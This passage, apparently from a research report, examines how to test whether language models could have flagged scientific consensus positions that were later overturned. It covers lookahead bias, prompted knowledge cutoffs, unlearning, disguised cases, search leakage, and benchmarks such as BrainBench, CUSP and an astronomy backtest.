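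A few institutions make most of these choices. The Jagiellonian Library in Kraków supplied 79% of the Polish text, so whatever it did not collect or scan is largely missing. Kocur also had to leave out the national library's newspapers and magazines, the best collection for the period, because the text was not open for download when the corpus was built. Researchers make further choices when they clean the text. Liu excluded 825 Chinese books that nobody could date, which leaves less of the kinds of writing that scholars have documented least.

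The selection also distorts what the model gives as the current date. The historian Benjamin Breen tested talkie before its release and reported the results in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. When he asked 100 copies of the model what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. One reply named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current president. Breen thinks the tuning books contributed, since one was an 1859 etiquette manual. A tester who asked talkie what doctors believe about a disease could therefore get the opinion of 1860 instead of 1930 and score it against the wrong consensus. Stating the date in the question should help, as should supplying the relevant papers, to the extent that the model can read them.

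Nobody can measure how much an archive's selection of texts reveals about the outcome, because there is no complete archive to compare it with. The effect is probably small for well-preserved medical journals of the late twentieth century and larger for the nineteenth. Training on complete runs of journals would reduce it, since scanning whole volumes captures forgotten papers along with famous ones, but would not eliminate it, because people still decided years afterwards which journals were worth scanning.

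## Can a present-day model be tested as if it did not know the outcome?

Vintage models are too weak to follow a long medical argument, so many testers use a present-day model and try to keep its knowledge of the outcome from affecting the answer. They can tell it to reason as of an earlier date, delete the knowledge from the model, disguise the case, or use only reversals that came after its knowledge cutoff. With the first three methods, the model can still use much of what it knows about the outcome, especially in famous cases. The fourth method is sound if the tester controls what the model reads, but few reversals are recent enough to use.

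### Detecting knowledge of the future

A forecast about a past date has lookahead bias if it draws on information from after that date. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, make this precise by splitting an outcome into two parts:

outcome = best prediction from the information available at the time + surprise

Nobody could have predicted the surprise, so if a model's predictions correlate with it, the model must have used later information. Similarly, someone who correctly calls 75 of 100 fair coin tosses has almost certainly seen the results.

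A high score on most questions could also reflect skill, so Sarkar and Vafa looked for things that skill could not have predicted. They gave Llama 2, a model from Meta, the opening of 1,000 company earnings calls from the autumn of 2019 and asked what risks each company would face in 2020. Although they told it to consider only information up to the call, 6.8% of its answers mentioned COVID-19, a name that did not yet exist. Without that instruction, 12.2% did. A subtler sign was that the model mentioned "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" in 8.0% of the risks for 2020, but in only 2.2% of the risks it listed for 2019 from calls a year earlier.

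Their other test used elections to the US House of Representatives. They gave the model the biographies of the two main candidates and told it to use only information from before election day. The model picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, even in races decided by two percentage points or less.

These tests can prove that a model used later information, but passing them does not rule this out. A tester could build a similar check for flags by adding old questions on which the evidence was balanced, such as which of two similar drugs would do better in a trial. A model that gets most of those right is probably remembering the results.

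### Telling the model to reason as of an earlier date

The easiest method is a prompted cutoff, an instruction such as "assume that you know nothing from after 1980". It works fairly well for questions directly about something that happened later. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried it on three models. The instruction changed the answer in the right way for about 82.5% of questions about facts, such as who is president, and 70% of questions about words whose meaning has changed.

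The rate fell to 19.2% when the later event affected the answer but the question did not ask about it. For example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them. The question does not mention the pandemic, but the models usually still answered 2021. Flags are much more like this third kind of question. A tester asks how strong the evidence for the acid theory is, and the discovery of *Helicobacter* affects the answer without appearing in the question.

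Better prompt wording helps models stay within a cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff and then recall a few relevant facts with their dates before answering. On a version of the causal questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50% to 66%. Asking it instead to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events.

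Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The correct answer was always no, which the model gave 72% of the time with a plain instruction and about 90% of the time with the improved one. Step-by-step thinking also helped on these simpler questions. Leakage in about 10% of answers is still a lot for a test in which a few correct flags could decide the result.

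A changed answer also doesn't show that the knowledge has stopped affecting the model. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models told to forget became as inaccurate as models that really did not know. Nine models answered 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, some settled before every model's cutoff and others after it. The models did better on the older questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

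The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data stopped before then, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a later cutoff, had a better score of 0.136 despite the instruction to forget. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but the result is hard to explain without leakage.

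The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on political ones. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, a prompted cutoff will work worst on the best-known scientific reversals.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal leakage. In Li and colleagues' study, models trained to reason at length wrote text free of later references 98.8% of the time, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' study, where the reasoning models tested did much better on the causal questions, but that study counted changed answers. Li and colleagues measured whether the forecasts were too accurate, which is what matters in a backtest.

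### Changing the date on the same evidence

Economic forecasters can check whether a model follows a knowledge cutoff set in the prompt. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) give a model a few economic statistics, a cutoff date and a supposed current date. In one example, they tell the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except the statistics in the prompt. They also tell it that today is 15 May 2005 and that the US central bank's interest rate is 3.0%, and they give it figures for growth and inflation. They then ask it to forecast the interest rate a year ahead.

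The tester runs this prompt many times, then repeats it with the same statistics and cutoff but with the date given as today's moved to well after the model's release. A model that ignored everything after 2002 would make the same forecasts in both versions, apart from random variation. If the forecasts differ by more than that, the stated date is letting the model use information it should ignore.

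A second test moves the cutoff up to the forecast date, so the model may use everything it knows up to 2005. A model that passed the first test could still fail this one, because it has read a great deal about the economy of 2005 and nothing about any date after its release. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. It would matter even if a tester had eliminated lookahead bias, since a model may have much more background knowledge about medicine in 1980 than about medicine this month.

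Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and none passed either test. Moving the date would be harder with a medical dossier, because every paper in it contains dates and mentions the techniques of its time.

### Knowing what people knew

To disregard information from after a given date, a model would need to know when each piece of information became public. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested this with 13 monthly economic statistics. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked to imagine that it was 5pm on that day and name the latest month for which the government had published a figure. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one statistic named a month whose figure had not yet been published.

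The model was usually wrong by only a few days, and each statistic caused problems on less than 7% of days, but several small errors added up. When Crane and colleagues told it to be less cautious, it made fewer errors in one direction and more in the other. Scientific results would probably be harder to date than unemployment figures, which newspapers report every month.

The model also blended different versions of the same number. When asked for a government's first estimate of economic growth, it gave a figure that partly reflected later revisions. A model asked how readers in 1955 saw Palmer's 1954 study of the stomach might likewise mix the original paper with later accounts of its flaws.

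### Playing a historical figure

A tester can also instruct the model to play a historical figure, such as Charles Darwin in 1882. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined what this changes inside a model. They used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal numerical state to separate true statements from false ones. They tested statements that a historical figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

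Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 adopt the figure's identity every time but changed the probe readings little. Even after training on 300 examples of the character's answers, the readings for the figure's false beliefs moved only 0.05 of the way from those typical of false statements to those typical of true ones. When challenged, the model maintained these beliefs 14% of the time. A more intensive kind of character training raised the shift to 0.12 and the rate to 62%. The probes may measure how familiar a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true, though the model's behaviour under challenge agrees with their readings.

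Historians have noticed the problem in the models' writing. In Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, experts saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the one from a real source of 1905 to 1914. One topic was beri-beri, a vitamin deficiency that many people then blamed on a fungus. The experts chose the real passage 56% of the time, a version of GPT-4o mini trained on period passages 30%, and ordinary GPT-4o 10%. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of the outputs contained remarks that revealed hindsight, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that".

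Role-play could also make a model's judgment look worse than it is. A model asked to play a stomach specialist of 1960 should defend the acid theory of ulcers, as most of them did. Its answer would show how well it can imitate the consensus, but the tester wants to know whether it can find flaws in that consensus.

A prompted cutoff is worth including because it is easy to add and reduces leakage. But if the model flags a famous case under a prompted cutoff, that is very weak evidence that it would have done so without knowing the outcome.

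### Removing the knowledge

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it can no longer produce certain information. Developers mostly want it for removing private data, copyrighted text and dangerous instructions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested unlearning on scientific claims, including 141 from papers that journals later retracted.

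The researchers wrote several questions about each claim and divided them into two sets. They then trained a model to forget the answers to the first set and checked whether it could still answer the second. If the training had removed the claim, accuracy should have fallen sharply on both sets. For the retracted papers, one standard method mostly made OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, forget the answers to particular questions rather than the claims themselves. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on the first set, but only from 85% to 78% on the second.

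Some harsher combinations removed more. With another method, Llama 3's accuracy on the second set fell from 76% to 13%. But its score on the MMLU exam also dropped from 65% to 51%, which suggests that the method damaged the model more broadly, and a test of the model's judgment would partly measure that damage.

The bacterial cause of ulcers would be much harder to remove than a claim from a single paper, because it appears in textbooks, treatment guidelines, articles about the Nobel Prize and the leaflets that come with antibiotics. Underwood and colleagues make the same point about history, where unlearning would have to remove a whole social context rather than one fact. Unlearning also requires access to the model's internal settings, so only the companies that make the strongest commercial models could use it on them.

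Replacing the knowledge may be an alternative to deleting it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small models on invented documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a statement of its fact. When they put a new false fact in the prompt, Qwen3-8B acted on it as its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% before the training. A reading of the model's internal state no longer showed signs that it represented the fact as false. However, it gave up the facts more easily under pressure than models trained on one fact at a time.

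This may eventually help, but a tester would have to choose the false fact carefully. The tester needs a model that is undecided, and one made to believe that acid causes ulcers would be a poor judge of the evidence for that claim.

### Disguising the case

A tester can also change the case instead of the model, replacing names, dates and places so that the model does not connect the evidence with the outcome it has read about. Whether this works depends on how easily the model can recognize the case from the remaining text.

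Sarkar and Vafa measured this with company earnings calls. They removed each company's name from 100 calls and asked GPT-4 which company was speaking. It was right 70% of the time, and 61% of the time when they also removed product names. In a separate set of 1,000 calls spread over twenty years, they removed all mentions of years and months. The model's guesses at the year correlated with the true year at 0.79. The more of a call the model read, the more often it identified the company.

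A dossier of medical papers is much longer than an earnings call, and a famous case has a distinctive sequence of events. If a tester calls the stomach "organ A" and the bacterium "agent B", the papers still describe an acid-filled organ, sores that heal under treatment and then come back, and a large study that failed to find agent B, and few other diseases fit that description.

A thorough disguise would also remove details needed to judge the case. A model can object to Palmer's stain only if it knows which stain Palmer used and what kind of organism was in question. If the tester hides both, the model's failure to object doesn't show poor judgment.

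Disguise is therefore more useful for obscure cases, where the model may have read about the outcome only a few times. After the model answers, the tester can ask which case it thinks the description is based on, and drop any case it recognises. However, the model may still be influenced by a resemblance that it does not report.

### Using reversals from after the cutoff

If experts reversed a consensus after the model's training ended, the model has no knowledge of the outcome for the tester to suppress, delete or disguise. Testing on such reversals is the only one of the four methods in which a present-day model truly does not know the outcome, provided the tester gets the date right.

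The stated cutoff is only a rough guide. The chat version of Llama 2 has two cutoffs, September 2022 for its main training data and July 2023 for its tuning data. Later documents can get into training by accident, as Crane and colleagues note, and the people who help tune a model may pass on their knowledge of recent events. Companies may also update a model after release. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, lists this risk in *Backtesting with LLMs* but has never detected it in its own tests. Eliseev and Seleznev avoid the term "cutoff" as too vague and recommend counting from the release date.

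A model can also have less information than its cutoff suggests. For most of the statistics that Crane and colleagues examined, Claude's errors roughly doubled in the run-up to its stated cutoff of April 2024. The samples were small, but a likely reason is that news appears at once, while books and academic papers about an event take months or years to follow. A model may have been trained on press reports of a new trial but on none of the detailed criticism of it.

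The relevant date for a scientific reversal is when the decisive evidence became public, not when the official position changed. A case is safe to use if the first public report of that evidence, including any conference talk or draft, came after the model's release.

This leaves few cases. FutureSearch puts the usual gap between a model's cutoff and the present at 6 to 12 months, and warns that using an older model to lengthen the gap drastically reduces quality. Li and colleagues point out that the newest models have the fewest usable questions, and that a comparison between models can use only questions that came after all their cutoffs.

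### Leaks through search

A model that does not know the outcome can still look it up. Forecasting systems usually search the web for evidence, and testers often restrict the search to pages dated before the cutoff. This filter is unreliable because pages can have wrong dates or include later edits. Later events can also affect which results the search returns, as in Paleka and colleagues' search for "wuhan".

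Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured the effect by splitting a model's explanation into separate factual claims and finding the earliest date at which each was public knowledge. They also estimated how much each claim influenced the forecast. To do this, they showed the model different combinations of the claims and calculated how much its prediction changed on average when a given claim was added, a quantity known as the claim's Shapley value. The leakage rate is then

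leakage rate = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim became known only after the cutoff and 0 otherwise. Suppose an explanation contains three claims with values of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the first is too late. One claim in three has leaked, but the leakage rate is 60%, because that claim did most of the work.

On 827 questions settled after every model's cutoff, three models had leakage rates of 0.2% to 0.6% without search. With date-filtered search, the rates were 16.7% to 18.5%. Since the models could not have remembered these outcomes, nearly all of the increase must have come from the pages they found.

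Zhang and colleagues then built a system that checks the date of every claim, discards the late ones, searches for replacements and writes the forecast using only the claims that passed. On older questions, it cut the leakage rate of Qwen3.5 with search from 13.1% to 1.8%, while the Brier score worsened only from 0.146 to 0.161. The system barely affected predictions of US Supreme Court decisions, but it made the model clearly worse at ranking shares by how they would perform in the early months of the pandemic, because its earlier skill at that task had largely been memory.

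This method is the best available audit of a written answer, but it can miss the use of hindsight in choosing what to flag. Zhang and colleagues concede that their system blocks later knowledge without removing it. A model that knows how the ulcer debate was resolved could pick Palmer's stain out of a hundred papers and base its whole objection on facts published by 1954. Every claim would then pass the date check, and the leakage rate would be zero.

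FutureSearch avoids the problem of edited pages by saving copies in advance. When it writes a forecasting question, its software collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages on the subject. Its forecasting models can later search only those copies. The first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and the second has about 1,500 questions and 15 million pages.

Researchers would have to start a similar archive for science before anyone knows which findings will be overturned, then wait for the reversals. Starting early would also prevent the tester from choosing documents with the outcome in mind. For reversals that have already happened, a fixed set of journal papers is a reasonable substitute, because published papers change much less than web pages.

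### Comparing the four methods

A tester can combine the methods by running the same model on old reversals with a prompted cutoff and on new ones from after its release, then reporting the two scores separately. Sarkar and Vafa recommend something similar for economics. A much better score on the old cases would suggest leakage, though the new cases might just be harder.

| Method | Leakage | Strength of the model | Supply of cases |
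|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted cutoff | High; in forecasting, about half of the advantage remained | Any model, including the strongest | All past reversals |
| Unlearning | High, unless the training also damages other knowledge | Only models whose settings the tester can change | All past reversals, but each needs its own training |
| Disguise | High for famous cases, uncertain for obscure ones | Any model | Mostly obscure reversals |
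| Reversals after the cutoff | Low with fixed documents, substantial with date-filtered search | Any model, but the newest have the shortest window | Few |

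## Have models with early cutoffs foreseen later discoveries?

Models have predicted later discoveries to some extent, but mostly when the tester supplied the possible answers. Language models have beaten neuroscientists at telling real experimental results from altered ones, and the better models can usually pick out the technique behind a discovery published after their training ended. Models have done much worse at judging whether a particular advance would happen.

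Predicting a later discovery is harder than flagging that a consensus may be wrong, but both require working out what a set of studies implies beyond what their authors concluded.

### A physics model that stops in 1900

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis resembles a small version of Hassabis's Einstein Test. Hla built GPT-1900, a vintage model like talkie and TypewriterLM but with only 3.29 billion parameters. Hla then gave it observations that later led physicists to quantum theory and relativity.

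Hla first trained the model on 22 billion tokens of old text, then on physics texts, then on example questions and answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. According to Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, each problem presents an observation that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to reason about why the physics it learned fails.

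This version scored 0.58 on Hla's evaluation problems, and a later one did better. Hla gives no human score for comparison. Hla also took this version from the point in training where its score peaked, which inflates the result just as reporting the best of several prompts would. Hla expects the model to do well only on physics prompts and warns that users may have to adjust its settings to get good answers.

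The 1900 cutoff is also not strict. Hla's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes the physics texts as dating from before 1905. In December 1900, Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts, and in 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published the equations that special relativity uses, so texts from those years could contain part of the answer. Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base model also "includes some post-1900 data" and describes a second line of models built to exclude it. Only results from that second line would be much use as a backtest.

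Even with a perfect cutoff, the people who write the prompts largely choose which anomalies the model considers. A physicist in 1899 had to pick the photoelectric effect out of many unexplained results, most of which later fit the old theories. The irregular orbit of Uranus, for example, looked like a failure of Newton's theory of gravity until astronomers found Neptune in 1846 and its pull explained the irregularities. A test of whether a model can flag the anomalies that matter would need to include puzzles like that one and check whether the model wrongly flags them too.

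### Predictions from old astronomy papers

In *Sibyl*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Blagoy Rangelov of Texas State University describes a system in which a model is given the literature and chooses what to predict. The system assembled 14,400 papers on X-ray binaries, pairs of stars in which a neutron star or black hole pulls gas from its companion. Using only the papers from before 2015, it wrote 60 predictions, then checked them against the later papers. For example, it predicted that neutron stars with stronger magnetic fields would be fainter at radio wavelengths.

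Later papers confirmed 11 of the predictions, or 18%, and refuted or weakened 4. Another 22 were only partly testable, and nobody had tested the remaining 23. Mao argues, about a similar backtest in astronomy, that what scientists later did does not depend on a grader. In Sibyl, however, a Claude model decided which papers counted as confirmation.

Whether 18% is good depends on what chance would give, which Rangelov has not yet measured. Rangelov lists comparisons with randomly paired findings and with a human expert as future work. Chance can be estimated roughly from the 15 predictions that got a clear verdict. If each had been a guess between two directions, such as brighter or fainter, about 7 or 8 would have come true, and 11 or more would have come true about 6% of the time.

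Rangelov's own audit weakens this mildly encouraging result. It found that 4 of the 11 confirmed predictions had drawn on papers from after the cutoff. Without those four, the confirmation rate falls to 7 of 56, or 12.5%. Among predictions with clear verdicts, it falls to 7 of 11, and coin tosses would do at least that well 27% of the time.

Coin tosses are also an imperfect comparison. Some of the predictions specified more than a direction. For example, the prediction that the X-ray output of certain binaries lags star formation by 30 to 60 million years would be hard to get right by luck. But an astrophysicist might have found many of the predictions obvious, and researchers may be more likely to publish when they confirm a relationship than when they find none.

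The more serious problem is that Claude Sonnet, a present-day model, wrote the predictions. Its training data probably include many of the papers that confirmed them. Removing late papers from the files doesn't remove them from the training data, so the result is weak evidence of what a system limited to 2014 could have foreseen. The result might be more useful as a list of 23 questions that nobody has yet investigated.

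### Picking the real result

The most favourable evidence comes from an older study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a test called BrainBench. The researchers took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a substantially different result. For example, they might change "decreases" to "increases" throughout. Test-takers had to pick the original.

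The 15 language models tested averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from the people who rated themselves most expert on an item raised the human average to only 66.2%. Some of the models had only 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and did about as well as larger ones.

The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version of an abstract and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Like bits per byte, perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to a text, but it averages over tokens instead of bytes. The models did not answer questions or explain their choices.

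The team found no sign that the models had memorized the test papers, some of which might have circulated as drafts before the models were trained. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract and not just reacting to clumsy edits.

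However, the rest of the abstract may hint at the result. Scientists write the opening of an abstract after seeing the data, and they tend to mention background that makes their result look sensible. This resembles the hindsight bias Fischhoff found in students. The human experts saw the same openings, so the comparison with the models is fair, but both scores probably overstate how well anyone could have predicted these results before the experiments.

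The scoring method has a bigger drawback for reversals. A model that picks the less surprising text picks the result that best fits the literature it was trained on, and when a consensus is wrong, that literature favors the wrong result. A model trained on text up to 1988 would probably have rated the true result of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, that the heart-rhythm drugs killed people, as more surprising than a false version in which they saved lives. BrainBench contains mostly ordinary results, so a model could do very well on it and still miss every reversal.

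One finding from BrainBench suggests that models could be useful as critics. The items that were hard for models were mostly not the ones that were hard for people, with an average correlation of only 0.15, and a second opinion is more valuable when its errors differ from those of the first. The correlation between one model and another was 0.75, so agreement among several models is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent readers would be.

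### Predicting results across the sciences

Scores were far lower in a more recent test. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about recently published experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. According to Scale AI, the data company where much of the team works, experts summarised the set-up of each experiment and the model had to forecast the outcome. *SciPredict* reports that the best models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and human experts about 20%.

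The difference between this result and BrainBench's 81% seems to come mostly from the tests, since human scores were also much lower, at 20% rather than 63%. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so these questions clearly left much more room for error. The best models still roughly matched the experts, but without the clear lead that models had on BrainBench.

The models also reported similar confidence whether they were right or wrong. The human experts could tell which outcomes they could predict without running the experiment, and were about 80% accurate on those. The models' confidence was informative on BrainBench, but researchers calculated it from the gap in perplexity between two texts. A user who asks a chatbot how sure it is gets self-reported confidence, which is less reliable.

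This matters for flags because a model that raises ten with equal confidence doesn't help a reader decide which to investigate.

### Will it happen, and when?

CUSP, also from 2026, covers much more ground. Its builders collected 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight fields from medicine to materials science. Most came from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* or from widely read AI papers, and some were records on AI benchmarks. They turned these into four tasks:

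- say whether a stated advance will happen by a given date;
- choose the technique that made it possible from several candidates;
- propose a solution to the problem it solved, which another model grades from 0 to 10;
- name the month in which it will become public.

The six models were GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Llama 3.3 from Meta, and DeepSeek R1. Stronger models have since been released, so the scores reflect AI performance up to early 2026.

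The models averaged between 48% (chemistry) and 65% (environmental science) when choosing the technique. When predicting whether the advance would happen, they averaged between 46% and 52%, no better than chance. Their proposed solutions were detailed and plausible but often differed from what scientists did. These solutions scored highest in biology, where they averaged about 4 out of 10.

The researchers then let the models search the web, either with no limit or only for pages from before a cutoff. The earlier literature generally helped. But in a set of 500 questions, the clearest gains were on events from before each model's training cutoff, probably because a search up to that date can find the published result. The table covers only events from after each model's training cutoff. Each cell gives the score without search, then with earlier literature, then with unlimited search.

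| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 53% / 49% / 55% | 57% / 58% / 67% | 48% / 49% / 58% |
| Which technique? | 82% / 77% / 92% | 72% / 70% / 81% | 57% / 64% / 76% |
| Proposed solution (0–10) | 5.1 / 5.3 / 5.4 | 4.0 / 4.1 / 4.4 | 4.2 / 4.3 / 4.7 |
| Date (0–1) | 0.24 / 0.31 / 0.75 | 0.27 / 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.35 / 0.43 / 0.56 |

Access to the earlier literature made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Claude on these events, and helped DeepSeek R1 somewhat with techniques and dates. Missing information was therefore not the main obstacle, and supplying a dossier may not help a model that can't already judge the evidence. However, CUSP's models searched for their own material, and a well-built dossier might help them more than what they found.

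The near-chance scores on whether an advance would happen seem to be partly due to the questions, because GPT-5.4 got only 55% even when it could look up the answer. CUSP pairs true claims with altered versions, and a model that gives both the same answer scores 50%. One true claim, from a paper on metal catalysts, was that forces between metal atoms outweigh the effect of the material underneath. The altered version added "for particle sizes below 2 nm", a condition the abstract did not mention, so the correct answer was listed as no. GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered yes. Getting this detail wrong is little evidence of whether the model could have predicted the discovery.

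People did better, so the questions were not impossible. On 100 events in AI research, human participants judged 73% of the claims correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same evidence. They were also better at choosing techniques, scoring 67% to GPT-4o's 40%. But the researchers recruited the participants after many of the events had happened. Participants were told to skip anything they recognised, but the researchers acknowledge that some events may still have been familiar. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and much worse than GPT-5.4 at choosing techniques.

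### Why the predicted dates were late

All six models tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o. CUSP scores a date as exp(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a forecast off by seven months gets about 0.5 and one off by two years gets 0.09. Predicting the events' average date every time would have done better than every model.

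Part of this lateness comes from CUSP including only advances that had happened by March 2026. If a forecaster in 2024 correctly expected a hundred research goals to take three years on average, only the ones achieved unusually fast would get into CUSP, and on those the forecaster would look too slow. The average-date rule, in contrast, benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have calculated that average beforehand.

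The builders have also written questions about events that had not yet happened, which avoids this problem. In one, the models had to predict when an AI system would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, given that the record in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is only one question, but it suggests that the models may really be too conservative, at least about AI. The timing matters little for flags, unless the tester asks when experts will change their minds.

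### Recognising a result and judging a claim

Models easily beat the experts on BrainBench but were near chance on part of CUSP. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. On BrainBench, a model only has to rate the true result as slightly more plausible than the false one. It doesn't have to judge whether either is likely. CUSP's question about techniques is similar, because it takes for granted that the advance occurred and asks only how. A question such as "Will this happen by November?" gives the model nothing to compare, so it has to judge how much evidence is enough.

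That bar varied by model. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 tended to answer yes, most of the others tended to answer no, and only DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced. All six were overconfident on these questions, with an average gap of 16 to 31 percentage points between their confidence and their accuracy. On the choice of technique, GPT-5.4 and Claude had gaps of only 2 or 3 points.

A user who asks an AI whether a medical guideline is wrong is asking about a single claim. A model that leaned towards yes would raise false alarms, and one that leaned towards no would miss real errors, however well it understood the studies. A tester could separate this bias from the model's understanding of the evidence by also showing it pairs, each with one consensus that fell and a similar one that held up, and asking which had the weaker support. A model that did well on the pairs but badly on single claims would understand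 the evidence but use the wrong threshold for calling a consensus wrong, which further training might correct.

A model can also raise good flags without picking the right results. A model in 1988 that gave a 25% chance to the heart-rhythm drugs causing more deaths would have chosen the wrong version of the trial's abstract, but its estimate would still have given doctors a very good reason to run the trial.

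## Has a test of this kind caught accepted findings that later fell?

No published study appears to have run the full test on many major consensus positions, including ones that held up. The closest is an astronomy backtest that Mao released in August 2026. Its questions, written from old papers, picked out some findings that later papers refuted. But the questions concerned single findings, often already in dispute, and a language model did most of the grading. Studies of medical advice and of replication test related abilities, with mixed results.

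### Freezing the questions first

Mao, an independent researcher, judges AI-written research questions by what scientists later did about them, whereas the usual method is to ask experts or another model how interesting the questions are. The test covers the atmospheres of planets orbiting other stars, a field in which observations from the James Webb Space Telescope began to settle old arguments in 2022.

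A question-writing system gets 2,512 papers from 2015 to 2020 and has to list the papers behind each question. Mao freezes the questions before searching any later papers. A program then finds the eight most similar abstracts among 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026, and GPT-4.1 reads them and gives each question two labels:

- The outcome label records what became of the question: answered, partly addressed, raised by other scientists but still open, or not addressed.
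- The premise label records what became of the claim behind the question: supported, refuted, weakened, still plausible, or not applicable.

Mao separates the labels because scientists sometimes answer a question by showing that its premise was false. Mao counts this outcome as a success for the question, and it is the closest thing in the study to a correct flag.

### A planet that seemed short of water

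In 2017 two astronomers reported that the atmosphere of HD 209458 b, a hot giant planet, held far less water than a planet with the Sun's mix of elements should have. A system built by Mao's group extracted claims from the pre-2021 papers, looked for conflicts and weak points among them, and flagged this result as resting on a single dataset. The frozen question was whether the shortage was real or a product of the assumptions in the analysis, and the proposed test was to compare independent methods on the same data and on other data.

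By 2025 three teams had done roughly that. One reanalysed observations from the Hubble and Webb telescopes. Another showed that different assumptions about the planet's chemistry could change the estimate from a severe shortage to a normal amount. A third measured the planet's water using ground-based observations. All three results were consistent with a normal amount, so the shortage had come from the earlier analysis.

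This flag looks very good because it identified a weakness visible in the old papers and a way to test it. The system deserves credit for noticing that weakness, the reliance on one dataset, but people added the doubt about the shortage. The system's original question assumed the shortage was real. People who knew the later literature reworded the question before Mao froze it, and Mao concedes that the refutation could be recorded only because of that change.

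The case was also one of only ten questions. Later papers answered two, including this one, and partly addressed seven, while one was still open.

### 125 questions from each method

Mao then compared automatic methods on a larger collection of 4,040 earlier and 5,754 later papers. In direct prompting, GPT-4.1 read a sample of abstracts and proposed the most valuable open questions. The other two main methods used a simple program to find pairs of conflicting abstracts about the same object, such as one reporting a molecule and one reporting a failure to find it. One method then turned each conflict into a question with a fixed template, and the other had GPT-4.1 word the question.

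The baselines were two simpler methods that used template questions about whether a paper's main result held up, for highly cited papers and for papers picked at random.

| Method | Any follow-up | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicts in a fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Conflicts worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 12.8% |
| Highly cited papers | 87% | 26% | 3.2% |
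| Random papers | 73% | 11% | 0% |

Direct prompting produced questions that were too broad for later research to count against them. Only 5% named a particular object, compared with at least 95% of the questions built on conflicts. A question such as how to understand these atmospheres better has no premise for scientists to refute, and those in an active field will always do something relevant to it.

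The 12.8% is 16 refuted premises out of 125, a clear improvement on direct prompting. It is weaker evidence about catching errors in a consensus. When one paper reports a molecule and another can't find it, the field has already published both sides, and there is a fair chance that one of them is wrong. An error there is much easier to catch than an error in a finding that nobody disputes.

A crude rule, asking whether highly cited results held up, also did about as well as the template. It led to four refuted premises, including the water shortage on HD 209458 b. The rule benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the citation counts included citations made after 2020, and a famous result attracts more citations when people dispute it.

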